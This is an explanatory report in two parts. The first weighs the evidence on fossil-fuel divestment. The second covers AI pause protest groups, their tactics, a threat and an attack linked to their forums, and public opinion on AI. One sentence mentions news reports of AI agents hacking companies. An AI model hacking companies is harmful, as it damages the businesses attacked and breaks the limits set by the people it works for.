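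By June 2024, nearly two-thirds of the universities in a global ranking had said they would divest from carbon-intensive energy companies, according to Times Higher Education's *Global university fossil fuel divestment 'nearing tipping point'* (2024). But university endowments are small compared with pension funds and insurers, which account for most of the movement's headline total.

### What the $40 trillion total counts

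*Trillions Of Dollars Committed To Fossil Fuel Divestment* (CleanTechnica, 2025) reports a total of $40.76 trillion, from the advocacy group Stand.earth, for 1,667 institutions with divestment commitments. The total covers all the assets they manage, including government bonds, office buildings and shares in software companies. An institution counts in full even if its commitment is limited. For example, a pension fund with $100 billion that sells $200 million of coal shares adds $100 billion to the total, 500 times what it sold.

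Partial divestment is common among the largest institutions in the movement's Divestment Database, which lists the insurer Allianz and CalPERS, California's largest public pension fund, as having given up only coal. Many of the database's 1,731 entries are churches, town councils and small family pension funds that promised to sell all their fossil-fuel holdings, but they add little to the total assets. That total rose from $50 billion to $2.6 trillion in the year to September 2015, and large pension funds and private companies accounted for more than 95% of the new figure, according to IR Impact's *Movement to divest from fossil fuels grows 50-fold in past year* (2015).

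Norway's government pension fund made one of the commitments that year. In June 2026 it was Europe's largest investor in fossil fuels, with $91.3 billion, according to *Investing in Climate Chaos 2026* (2026), a study of more than 8,400 institutional investors by the German environmental group Urgewald. Together, these investors held about $6.5 trillion in fossil-fuel shares and bonds, less than a sixth of the movement's headline total. The title of Stand.earth's *$39.2 trillion in capital blocked from fossil fuels* (2021) was therefore misleading.

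How much institutions have actually sold is much harder to establish. Corporate Watch's *Beyond Divestment* (2023) found that only 60 institutional investors, about 3% of BP's shareholders and 4% of Shell's, had sold all their shares in both companies. Of the 20 investors that had cut their holdings in either company the most, more than a quarter had bought more shares in the other.

### Why a sale of shares may change little

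When a university sells its Shell shares, another investor buys them, and Shell neither gains nor loses money. The sale matters financially only if the buyer insists on a lower price. If a share costs $100 and its owner expects to earn $9 a year from it, the expected return is 9%. If the price falls to $90, the expected return rises to 10%. The company must then offer investors about 10% to raise money by issuing new shares. This required return is its cost of capital, so a project expected to return 9.5% is no longer worth funding.

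Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, estimated how far divestment raises it. They compared a market in which everyone is willing to own any share with one in which some investors refuse to own "dirty" companies. The extra gap in the cost of capital between dirty and clean companies is approximately:

MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

| Term | Meaning | Value in their example |
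|---|---|---|
| MRP | Market risk premium, the extra yearly return investors expect from shares over safe assets | 6% |
| V_D | Dirty companies' share of the stock market's value | 27% |
| γ | Share of investors' wealth belonging to those who refuse to own dirty companies | 2% |
| ρ | Correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares, where 1 means they always move together | 0.93 |

The third part of the formula is the wealth of investors who divest divided by the wealth of those left to buy the shares. With γ at 2%, it is 0.02/0.98, or about 0.0204. The remaining investors must hold more dirty shares than they otherwise would, which makes their portfolios less balanced. This adds risk only to the extent that dirty shares move differently from clean ones, which the last part of the formula measures. With a correlation of 0.93, that part is 1 − 0.93², or about 0.135.

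Multiplying 6% by 0.27, 0.0204 and 0.135 gives a gap of about 0.0045 percentage points, which Berk and van Binsbergen report as 0.44 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). If the whole gap fell on a dirty company that raised $1 billion, its investors would require about $45,000 more a year, which is too little to make any company cancel an oil field.

Different assumptions give larger results:

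| Assumptions | Extra cost of capital (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original example | 0.0045 |
| Dirty companies are 18% of the market, with a correlation of 0.8 | 0.008 |
| 33% of wealth divests | 0.11 |
| Both of these changes | 0.19 |
| 82% of wealth divests, otherwise as in the original example | 1.0 |

The 33% figure comes from industry groups that promote this kind of investing, so it is probably too high. The example covers every company left out of an ethical share index, not just fossil-fuel producers. These producers are a smaller part of the market, which reduces the effect, but their shares depend heavily on the oil price, which increases it. If they made up 5% of the market, had a correlation of 0.6 with other shares and were 1.5 times as volatile as the market, the effect would still be under 0.01 points.

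The model's most questionable assumption is that everyone else buys whenever the price is slightly attractive. Many funds follow fixed rules, and an index fund does not buy more Shell shares because their price has fallen. With fewer willing buyers, the price would have to fall further. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore also checked real prices. When a company joined the ethical index, its share price rose by about 0.24%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

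### Studies that find financial effects

Company managers seem to think the difference is much larger. *Climate Capitalists* (Gormsen, Huber and Oh, 2024) examines the cost of capital that managers believe their companies face. It was similar for high-emitting and low-emitting companies until 2016, when sustainable investing began to grow quickly. Since then the average gap has been about one percentage point, more than 200 times the model's estimate. Some of the largest energy companies and utilities have also begun to use a lower cost of capital for their greener divisions.

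Managers choose projects using the cost of capital they perceive, so a gap in perceived cost could affect investment even if they are wrong about the market. But the gap is too large for share sales to explain under Berk and van Binsbergen's assumptions. Divestment is also only part of sustainable investing, and managers may have been reacting to the prospect of stricter climate laws as well.

Becht, Pajuste and Toniolo (2023), in *Voice Through Divestment*, found that share prices of high-emitting companies fell after divestment pledges that spread widely on social media. Prices fell even for companies whose shares the pledging institution had not sold, so selling pressure cannot be the whole explanation. Investors may have taken a popular pledge as a sign that opinion was turning against fossil fuels and that governments would follow. However, a fall in price affects the cost of capital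 only while it lasts, and other climate news could have contributed to it.

In 2018 Shell said in its annual report that the divestment campaign could have a "material adverse effect" on its share price and access to capital, according to S&P Global. Companies list many risks in annual reports that never materialise, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence that divestment did any damage.

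New finance matters more directly to oil and gas companies than trade in their existing shares. *Does the fossil fuel divestment movement impact new oil and gas fundraising?* (Cojoianu, Ascui and colleagues, 2021) examined bank loans and new issues of shares and bonds in 33 countries from 2000 to 2015. Oil and gas companies raised less money in countries where more institutions had pledged to divest from them, especially where environmental policy was strict. The pledges may have caused this, but institutions are also likely to make more pledges in a country that is turning against oil.

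Some of the money evidently went abroad, since Cojoianu and colleagues found that lenders in countries with strict environmental policies lent more to foreign oil and gas companies. Francisco Ascui told the University of Edinburgh Business School (2021) that oil and gas finance worldwide still grew by more than 8% a year. He concluded that the movement was having an effect, but not nearly a large enough one.

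The strongest evidence for a financial effect comes from studies of bank lending. Marcin Kacperczyk and José-Luis Peydró found that high-emitting companies received less credit after their banks made climate commitments. These companies shrank but did not become cleaner. Daniel Green and Boris Vallee found that coal companies whose banks restricted lending to the industry borrowed less and were more likely to close coal-fired power plants.

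Berk and van Binsbergen argue that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves little because someone else will fund it. Their argument is more convincing for a large oil company, which can sell bonds worldwide, than for a coal company that depends on a few banks. A new bank has to assess the coal company from scratch, and many banks were leaving coal at the same time.

### Could divestment make polluters worse?

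Even if divestment raises the cost of capital, it may not reduce pollution. Hartzmark and Shue (2023) argue in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that it could increase pollution instead. A cleaner production method usually costs a lot at first and pays off over many years, while an old, dirty plant brings in money immediately. When capital becomes expensive, distant profits are worth less to a company, so it has a reason to keep the old plant running.

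In 2021 the insurer Travelers emitted about 33,000 tonnes of carbon, while Martin Marietta, which makes cement and other building materials, emitted about 5.1 million. Ethical investors usually prefer Travelers, but an insurer has few emissions left to cut. Martin Marietta had invested in reducing its emissions per tonne of cement from 0.84 tonnes in 2016 to 0.77 in 2019. If financial pressure made it undo its efficiency gains since 2016, its emissions would rise by about a million tonnes a year, 30 times what Travelers emits.

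Hartzmark and Shue then looked for the same pattern in many companies. They divided the companies into five groups by emissions per dollar of revenue. The dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much per dollar as the cleanest. When an industry's share prices did badly, its dirtiest companies tended to emit more per dollar afterwards, while its cleanest hardly changed. Companies close to financial distress behaved similarly. Hartzmark and Shue left each company's shares out when they calculated its industry's performance, to make sure the company's own decisions were not causing the result.

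This evidence applies less well to oil and coal producers than to cement makers. The study counts emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys, but most of the emissions from oil occur when customers burn it. An oil company could become less efficient at its wells and still reduce total emissions by producing less. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that divestment is not counterproductive for investors who want polluting industries to shrink, as many fossil-fuel campaigners do. In the abstract of their 2026 version, they write more cautiously that such strategies "contain a counterproductive channel".

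The argument also conflicts with the claim that divestment has no financial effect. A 0.0045-point rise in the cost of capital will not close a coal mine or stop a cement company from buying cleaner equipment.

### Selling shares or voting with them

Shareholders who sell lose their votes, and the new owners probably care less about the climate. In Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk recommends buying shares instead, because investors can often replace a company's managers without owning a majority. Gas Outlook's *Viral divestment pledges tank gas, oil major shares* reports that shareholder activists also worry that divestment takes power away from responsible investors.

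In 2021, Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02% of ExxonMobil's shares, persuaded larger shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the board. But ExxonMobil continued to expand its oil and gas production. In 2024 it sued two investor groups over a climate proposal they wanted shareholders to vote on, and the groups withdrew the proposal.

Persuading a company also takes time and expertise. *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior* (2023) notes that ethical funds may lack the staff and incentive to do this, since it is cheaper to choose companies that already look clean. Threatening to sell gives the funds little extra influence if the sale would barely move the share price.

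The Dutch pension fund PFZW tried persuasion before divesting. After two years of intensive talks with oil and gas companies, it concluded that most were unwilling to align their business with the Paris Agreement. In 2024 it sold its holdings in 310 of them, including Shell, BP and TotalEnergies, and kept seven. A fund that sells only after publicly trying persuasion gives up shareholder votes that have proved of little use, and its explanation for selling is harder to dismiss as a gesture.

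Some investors now concentrate on bonds. Bondholders don't vote at annual meetings, so investors who refuse to buy new bonds give up no votes, and they withhold money that would go to the company. In June 2026 an association of 12 large Swiss pension funds and insurers advised its members to stop buying the debt of seven companies, including ExxonMobil, Chevron and Saudi Aramco. Other lenders may replace these investors, but refusing to buy bonds avoids the main objection to selling shares.

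### Stigma and the American climate debate

Schifeling and Hoffman think the divestment campaign influenced public debate more than finance. They used software to analyse 42,000 news articles about climate change from 2011 to 2015, and mapped which topics were connected. A topic is central in this map if it has strong links to other central topics, so a carbon tax becomes more central as more articles discuss it alongside the main issues of the day.

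Topics in the American climate debate of the time were grouped as conservative (denying climate change), liberal (adopting policies such as a carbon tax) or radical (abolishing fossil fuels). Roberts (2017) explains in *The McKibben effect* that radical topics were on the margins until the second half of 2012. By 2013 radical and liberal topics had both risen sharply and dominated the debate. They slumped from late 2014 to mid-2015, but stayed more central than before the divestment campaign.

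The business press also began to discuss "stranded assets", reserves or equipment that lose their value because climate policy or cheaper alternatives make them unusable. Like McKibben's argument, the term implies that companies must leave much of their fuel in the ground, but it presents the problem as a risk to investors instead of a moral wrong. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, warned insurers about this risk in 2015, though a central banker could hardly have condemned oil companies on moral grounds.

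Schifeling and Hoffman contrast this with Naomi Klein's 2014 book *This Changes Everything*, which blamed capitalism for climate change and had much less effect on the debate. They suggest that a radical idea spreads when moderates can translate it into their own terms. Financial analysts could do this with the idea of unburnable reserves, but not with a call to end capitalism. Their explanation is plausible for these two cases, but one comparison can't establish a rule.

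They call the result a positive radical flank effect, but they measured the prominence of moderate ideas, not support for moderate groups. The campaign was also radical mainly in its demand, since students asked trustees to sell shares and usually stayed within the law. In their survey experiments, Simpson and colleagues found that a radical group's demands made little difference to support for a moderate one. Both findings can be right, because a demand may bring a policy into the news without making any organisation more popular.

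The study cannot show how much of the change McKibben caused. During these years, the American government was also preparing new rules for power plants, and diplomats were negotiating the Paris Agreement. The think tank Carbon Tracker had published a report on unburnable carbon in 2011, before the campaign began, and McKibben drew on it for the Rolling Stone article. The campaign therefore probably popularised a financial argument that moderates had already developed. Greater prominence did not bring legislation, and the United States still has no national carbon tax.

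### Laws against boycotting energy companies

Divestment also gave the industry's political allies something to campaign against. In 2021 Texas passed a law requiring state pension funds to sell their shares in financial companies that boycott energy companies. It also barred public bodies from signing most large contracts with companies that would not promise in writing to avoid such boycotts. West Virginia, Kentucky, Oklahoma and other states passed similar laws. Supporters argued that taxpayers' money should not go to firms that were trying to damage a major local employer.

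State laws against boycotting fossil-fuel companies mainly affected banks and asset managers, not the universities and churches that had started the divestment movement. In 2022 Texas put BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, on its list of boycotters, and in March 2024 a fund that supports the state's schools withdrew $8.5 billion from it. BlackRock was an odd choice because, by Urgewald's count, it holds $553.3 billion in fossil-fuel shares and bonds, more than any other institution except Vanguard.

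The law cost Texas towns money too. Daniel Garrett and Ivan Ivanov found that five large banks stopped arranging bonds for local governments in Texas after the state passed this law and a similar one protecting gun companies. With less competition, these governments paid an estimated $303 million to $532 million in extra interest on $32 billion of borrowing. Refusing to do business can evidently raise the cost of capital when only a few firms provide the service.

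The laws have been challenged in court. A judge blocked Oklahoma's in 2024 after a retired state employee argued that it harmed pensioners, and a business association sued over the Texas law that year, arguing that it violated free speech.

Large American financial firms nevertheless retreated from their climate promises. The six largest US banks left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance around the start of 2025, and the alliance closed that October. BlackRock left a similar group for asset managers in January 2025, and Texas took it off the list in June. The firms faced pressure from the state laws, Donald Trump's return to the presidency, and lawsuits accusing asset managers of conspiring against coal. They had promised to align their lending or investments with net zero, not to sell all their fossil-fuel holdings, so their departure did not directly reverse any divestment pledges.

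Several European institutions, by contrast, have tightened their investment policies over climate. In 2025, PFZW stopped investing in BlackRock stock funds because the two disagreed on climate. The French reinsurer SCOR no longer buys shares or bonds of oil and gas companies that plan to expand production, and BNP Paribas's asset management arm refuses to lend to companies that explore for or produce oil and gas. But European institutions hold only 13% of the fossil-fuel investments that Urgewald identified. American asset managers dominate the list of largest holders, and they now have strong political reasons not to sell.

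## Protest for a pause in AI development: the groups and their actions

AI pause activists campaign to halt or suspend development of the most capable AI systems. They fear that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will build an AI that people cannot control and that could cause human extinction. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The companies did not pause, and the first pause group was protesting by May.

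### The four main groups

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht and held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), the Future of Life Institute has since become its largest single funder. In a mid-2026 funding appeal, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes put the group's total budget since 2023 at under $600,000. PauseAI had national groups in more than 15 countries at the time, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. Da Rui and Fournes warned that the money would run out in October 2026, but PauseAI was still holding rallies in November.

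PauseAI wants a binding international treaty, because a country that paused alone could fall behind the others. Its leaders think politicians need pressure more than better arguments. At a conference PauseAI held in Brussels in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group but asked for more public support. PauseAI therefore uses letters and marches to show how many voters care, an approach its leaders base on Charles Tilly's work.

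PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who used to work on animal welfare. It focuses on Congress and had about 30 local groups in the spring of 2026. That April, it arranged for at least 60 supporters to meet congressional staff.

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter met through PauseAI but wanted to break the law, which the group forbids. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, which had five co-leaders by April 2026. ControlAI is the most professional of the four groups, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. It grew out of the AI company Conjecture in 2023 and hired a blimp to fly over that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. Its most notable success was persuading British MPs and members of the House of Lords to sign a statement on the risk of extinction.

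| Group | Demand | Methods | Breaking the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A treaty pausing the development of advanced general-purpose AI | Marches, letters, conferences | Forbidden |
| PauseAI US | A global treaty halting work on the most capable AI | Lobbying, demonstrations | Forbidden |
| Stop AI | A permanent worldwide ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities | Blocking doors, demonstrations | Accepted if nonviolent |
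| ControlAI | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | Advertising, briefing politicians | Does not hold protests |

PauseAI's leaders see ControlAI as a partner that drafts policies and briefs politicians while PauseAI organises voters. They think the movement needs radical activists to widen the range of ideas people will discuss, but they refuse to ally with anyone they expect to encourage violence. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded.

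Stop AI has been hostile to people who share many of its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much AI safety research, and called the speaker a murderer. The speaker chaired a trust that helps oversee Anthropic. Two months later another protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who has also warned about extinction from AI.

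### Links to climate activism

Stop AI has the closest links to climate protest. In April 2022 Reichstadter went on a two-week hunger strike outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County, Florida, to draw attention to climate change. The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026), who interviewed him, also reports that early in 2026 members of Extinction Rebellion were mentoring Stop AI in "regenerative culture", their term for building healthy relationships within a group through mutual care.

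Stop AI argues on its website, much as Extinction Rebellion did, that nonviolent movements can win quickly when enough people cooperate. Reichstadter's idea of recruitment resembles the one Roger Hallam proposed in 2017. He told Morgan that the aim was "not necessarily about reaching everybody" but about finding a workable coalition of people willing to push back.

In February 2026 Hallam announced the launch of Pull the Plug, a British AI protest group with a different aim from the pause groups. The group's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* criticises misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage from data centres, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation of AI. It does not mention extinction or a pause.

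PauseAI has borrowed more selectively. *Why aren't we engaging in direct action*, an early appeal to people worried about AI, listed possible tactics such as pickets, slow marches, roadblocks, office occupations and "performative vandalism", with examples mostly from the British climate movement. PauseAI adopted only lawful methods. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* likens the newer public campaigning to climate advocacy and contrasts it with the AI safety movement's older habit of working quietly inside laboratories, governments and think tanks.

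### Protests from 2023 to 2026

Two people attended PauseAI's first British protest, outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. One was Joseph Miller, now the director of PauseAI UK, who described the protest to Foot for *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026).

Stop AI turned to blockades. In February 2025 police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's San Francisco offices. The defendants hoped to use their trial to put the danger of extinction before a jury. That November an investigator from the public defender's office walked on stage during a talk by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and served him with a subpoena to testify. The incident made national news. The trial had not taken place by February 2026.

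According to Morgan, Reichstadter left Stop AI in August 2025, but Stop AI says it removed him. On 1 September he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, taking vitamins and electrolytes but no calories. In a statement reproduced in *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, he called the companies' race to build more powerful AI an emergency. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, then began a similar protest outside Google DeepMind in London. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) counted three strikers.

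Reichstadter stopped after 30 days. The strikes got press coverage, but neither company responded. In early December he was in jail again, for allegedly disobeying a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI's premises.

PauseAI and groups concerned with AI's present-day harms marched through London in February 2026, from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Da Rui and Fournes put the turnout at 300 and call it the largest AI safety protest up to then. A figure of 500 has also circulated, but 300 is safer because it comes from the organisers, who rarely undercount their own marches. In July, hundreds of people marched between the San Francisco offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026).

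The most arrests came at a protest that the pause groups did not organise. On 10 August 2026 more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's Washington lobbying office. After two hours the police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, identifies the organisers as the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT. One student organiser spoke about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' spending on elections. Counting this as a protest for a pause would exaggerate how much civil disobedience the pause movement has produced.

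Interest in the pause groups rose sharply in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives", at a time of widespread news reports about AI agents hacking companies. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days, according to Foot, and the group demonstrated outside Downing Street on 15 September. Protest turnout has stayed far below the number of sign-ups.

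On 19 November Anthropic's shares began trading in the largest public offering ever, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) reports that Coxon was among them and that activists also protested in New York. Many of the protesters wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successors. Police handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. According to an officer cited in Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026), the four would get a ticket and a court date and then be released.

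PauseAI drew about 1,000 people on 21 November to what it called its largest rally, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). Two days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that he set eight conditions and would stop if the company met any one of them.

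*A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* (Davis, 2026) reports that Callender wants Anthropic to stop work on recursive self-improvement, stop training AI altogether, and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He has also asked for a warning that "AI might kill everyone", which would require far less of the company. On 2 December he was on his tenth day without food.

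Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug brought hundreds of people to London on 5 December for a march from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were at the front, and the placards included "Stop AI before it stops us" and complaints about data centres. The police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon.

### The 2025 threat and the 2026 attack

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its San Francisco headquarters to stay inside. Callers had told the police that Kirchner, Stop AI's 27-year-old co-founder, was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people", but no attack followed.

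The threat grew out of a dispute within Stop AI. Its new leader, Matthew Hall, wanted to talk about more than extinction, and Kirchner thought the group was abandoning its message. According to Morgan, Kirchner asked for access to the group's money and, when Hall refused, hit him several times in the head. Hall says Kirchner told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". The group expelled Kirchner and alerted the AI companies, and one member called the police as a precaution. Members say they knew of no specific threat. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

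On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The suspect, 20-year-old Daniel Moreno-Gama, also allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

Moreno-Gama had used both groups' public online forums. PauseAI said he had posted 34 messages on its chat server in two years, none of them an explicit call for violence. One message, from December 2025, read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

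These facts come largely from the groups themselves, which have an interest in distancing themselves from him. However, joining a public forum requires no commitment, and there is no evidence that anybody in either group encouraged or knew about the attack. Kirchner's case is different because he helped found and lead Stop AI, although the group expelled and reported him.

Critics blame the movement's language more than its organisation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young, anxious people even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology. He also thinks ignoring people's concerns can push a few of them towards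 extremes.

Some activists share Weiss-Blatt's worry. Kirchner's friends said he had become consumed by the thought that AI might harm his sister. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, publicly asked people to stop saying that AI might kill everyone by 2027. Hall believes that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". Hallam had rejected that view when he planned Extinction Rebellion. Stop AI now also talks about surveillance, job losses and autonomous weapons. After the attack on Altman's home, another of its leaders, Valerie Sizemore, argued that nonviolent protest had become more important because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

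### The dispute over civil disobedience

Many people in the movement say that AI could soon kill everyone, but few are willing to break the law to prevent it. Pho (2026) pointed this out in *From hunger strikes to human barricades* on 2 December, while Callender was on hunger strike.

Supporters of civil disobedience argue that warnings alone have failed. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes researchers and campaigners whose repeated warnings are ignored because powerful companies profit from the technology. It recommends taking direct action where the harm originates, as Ende Gelände does at German coal mines.

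Elmore wants "democratic change through democratic means". PauseAI's objection is mainly strategic. It fears that a reputation for rebellion would damage its credibility and make ordinary people less willing to join. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, used to work in finance, where a fund manager who loses money keeps his clients as long as everyone else loses money too. He thinks many politicians privately worry about AI but similarly keep quiet because they don't want to be the only ones speaking out. He expects them to speak up once the concern looks normal, so PauseAI tries to look as mainstream as possible.

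This strategy depends on having time to build a large movement. PauseAI's leaders accept that time may be short, but they expect a sudden crisis to bring in many new supporters if the organisation is ready for them. The surge of sign-ups in September 2026 fits that expectation, though it has not yet led to a treaty or a pause.

Hunger strikes divide people for different reasons, since they need not break any law and mainly endanger the striker. When Reichstadter's 2025 statement appeared on a forum for effective altruists, one reader reported the post to the moderators, fearing that the attention would encourage others to starve themselves. Another reader, commenting on *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned*, thought effective altruists were too quick to call such protests useless, and was about 90% confident that large nonviolent protests work. That confidence rests on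 research into large protests, which is weak evidence that one person's fast would work.

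## What the climate evidence implies for AI pause activism

Climate protesters drew a lot of attention without turning most people against climate policy, probably in part because most people already wanted something done. AI pause activists also have broad public support for regulation. But few people rank extinction among their top worries about AI, the protest groups are small and easy to confuse with one another, and no single government can grant their main demand.

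No published experiment seems to have tested how people react to AI protests, so we have to rely on comparisons with climate protest. Social Change Lab has asked donors for $52,750 to study how to mobilise people over AI risk, but its experiments would mainly compare messages. Its earlier research found that people worry most about AI-enabled warfare, and The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* treats this as the worry most likely to cause protests. But concern alone doesn't make people protest. Most Germans were concerned about climate change years before the school strikes began.

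### Public opinion on AI

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). In a September poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI development was too fast and 8% thought it was too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

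These answers do not show support for a pause. Someone who wants more regulation might be satisfied with a law requiring companies to publish their safety tests. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that a pause is broadly popular with Americans, but neither question was about a pause.

AI is also a low priority for most people. Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked it 29th of 39 issues in January, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. In a 2025 poll cited in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, existential risk was the lowest-ranked concern about AI in every demographic group. When YouGov asked about technology in general, 41% of Americans were concerned that it would end the human race, but only 14% were very concerned.

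A low ranking can change quickly. In Germany, far more people came to see the environment as a pressing issue during 2019. But those Germans were already worried about the problem the strikers were protesting, whereas many people who dislike AI are thinking of their jobs, privacy or electricity bills.

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but the size of the gap depends on the question. It is widest on whether the government has done too little (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *AI Topline*, 2026) and on how serious the risks are (YouGov, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026).

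| View | Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| AI is developing too fast | Labow, September 2026 | 76% | – | 54% |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 45% | 29% |
| AI needs more regulation | Navigator Research, October 2026 | 74% | 56% | 61% |
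| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | YouGov, 2026 | 46% | – | 37% |

Some Republicans may hesitate to say that a government led by their own president has done too little. Neither party has a clear lead with voters on AI yet. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage in September, but in Labow's poll 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

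### How the starting conditions compare

In Social Change Lab's *Expert survey on social movements and protest*, 69% of experts thought disruptive tactics were effective for issues that people already know about and support, such as climate change. Only 30% thought so for issues that people know about but don't widely support. AI fits neither description neatly, because people know about AI and favour regulating it, but many have never heard the argument that companies could lose control of it.

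Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, described a "massive awareness gap" to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Attention should therefore help an AI group more than a climate group whose audience already knows about the problem. But disruption is a poor way to explain a new issue. Few people could describe Just Stop Oil's demand even when the group was constantly in the news. ControlAI instead pays YouTube creators to make its case. One of these videos drew 1.6 million views, while all the videos on ControlAI's own channel drew just over 8,000 from 2025 to April 2026.

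Evidence from outside climate protest is also less encouraging. Rogers, Özden and colleagues studied British opinion after the group Animal Rising disrupted the 2023 Grand National horse race. The protest made the issue more salient, but its overall effects were mixed.

Moderate groups need to look different from radical ones to benefit from them. In the Austrian experiment, moderates gained clearly only when they distanced themselves from the radicals. The moderate group in the M25 survey, Friends of the Earth, was an old, familiar charity, and the AI movement has no equivalent. PauseAI, PauseAI US and Stop AI have similar names and overlapping demands. PauseAI can point to its ban on lawbreaking, but a television viewer who sees handcuffed protesters outside Anthropic probably won't know which group they belong to. Politicians who meet campaigners regularly are more likely to know.

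"Pause AI" is short enough for a headline and describes the demand better than "Just Stop Oil" did, but the details are harder to convey. At a San Francisco protest in March 2026, activists asked company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else did too. Other activists demand anything from a treaty to a permanent ban. Just Stop Oil's original demand only required one government to stop issuing licences.

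The AI movement lags furthest behind the climate movement in turnout. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people, while an estimated 1.4 million joined Germany's climate strike in September 2019. The best evidence that protest changes votes comes from those strikes, so it is weak evidence of what a few hundred people outside an office can achieve. Young people may be the easiest to recruit. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 who don't trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in a year.

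AI groups do have an easier choice of target, because they protest at the offices of the companies they blame. The connection is obvious, and blocking a company's front door delays far fewer strangers than blocking a motorway. In the climate experiments, the stated target made little difference to the activists' popularity, but inconveniencing bystanders probably reduced it.

Some activists are reluctant to criticise Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, complains that signs at the November protest outside the company included inside jokes and appeals to its conscience. One speaker shouted "shut it down!" and then took back the microphone to explain that they meant only recursive self-improvement. A reporter could easily mistake such a protest for an internal dispute.

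### The case for protesting now

PauseAI's leaders expect a sudden crisis to create an opportunity for a treaty, but only for a movement that is ready for it. Da Rui and Fournes use the term "moment of the whirlwind", borrowed from the writers Mark and Paul Engler, for the surge of participation that would follow the crisis.

The climate record partly supports preparing early. Extinction Rebellion spent months giving talks before it occupied central London, and an established organisation helped Australia's school strikes grow. But activists burn out and pupils leave school, so capacity built too early may be gone when it is needed. Germany's school strikes did not regain their old size even after the extreme heat of 2026.

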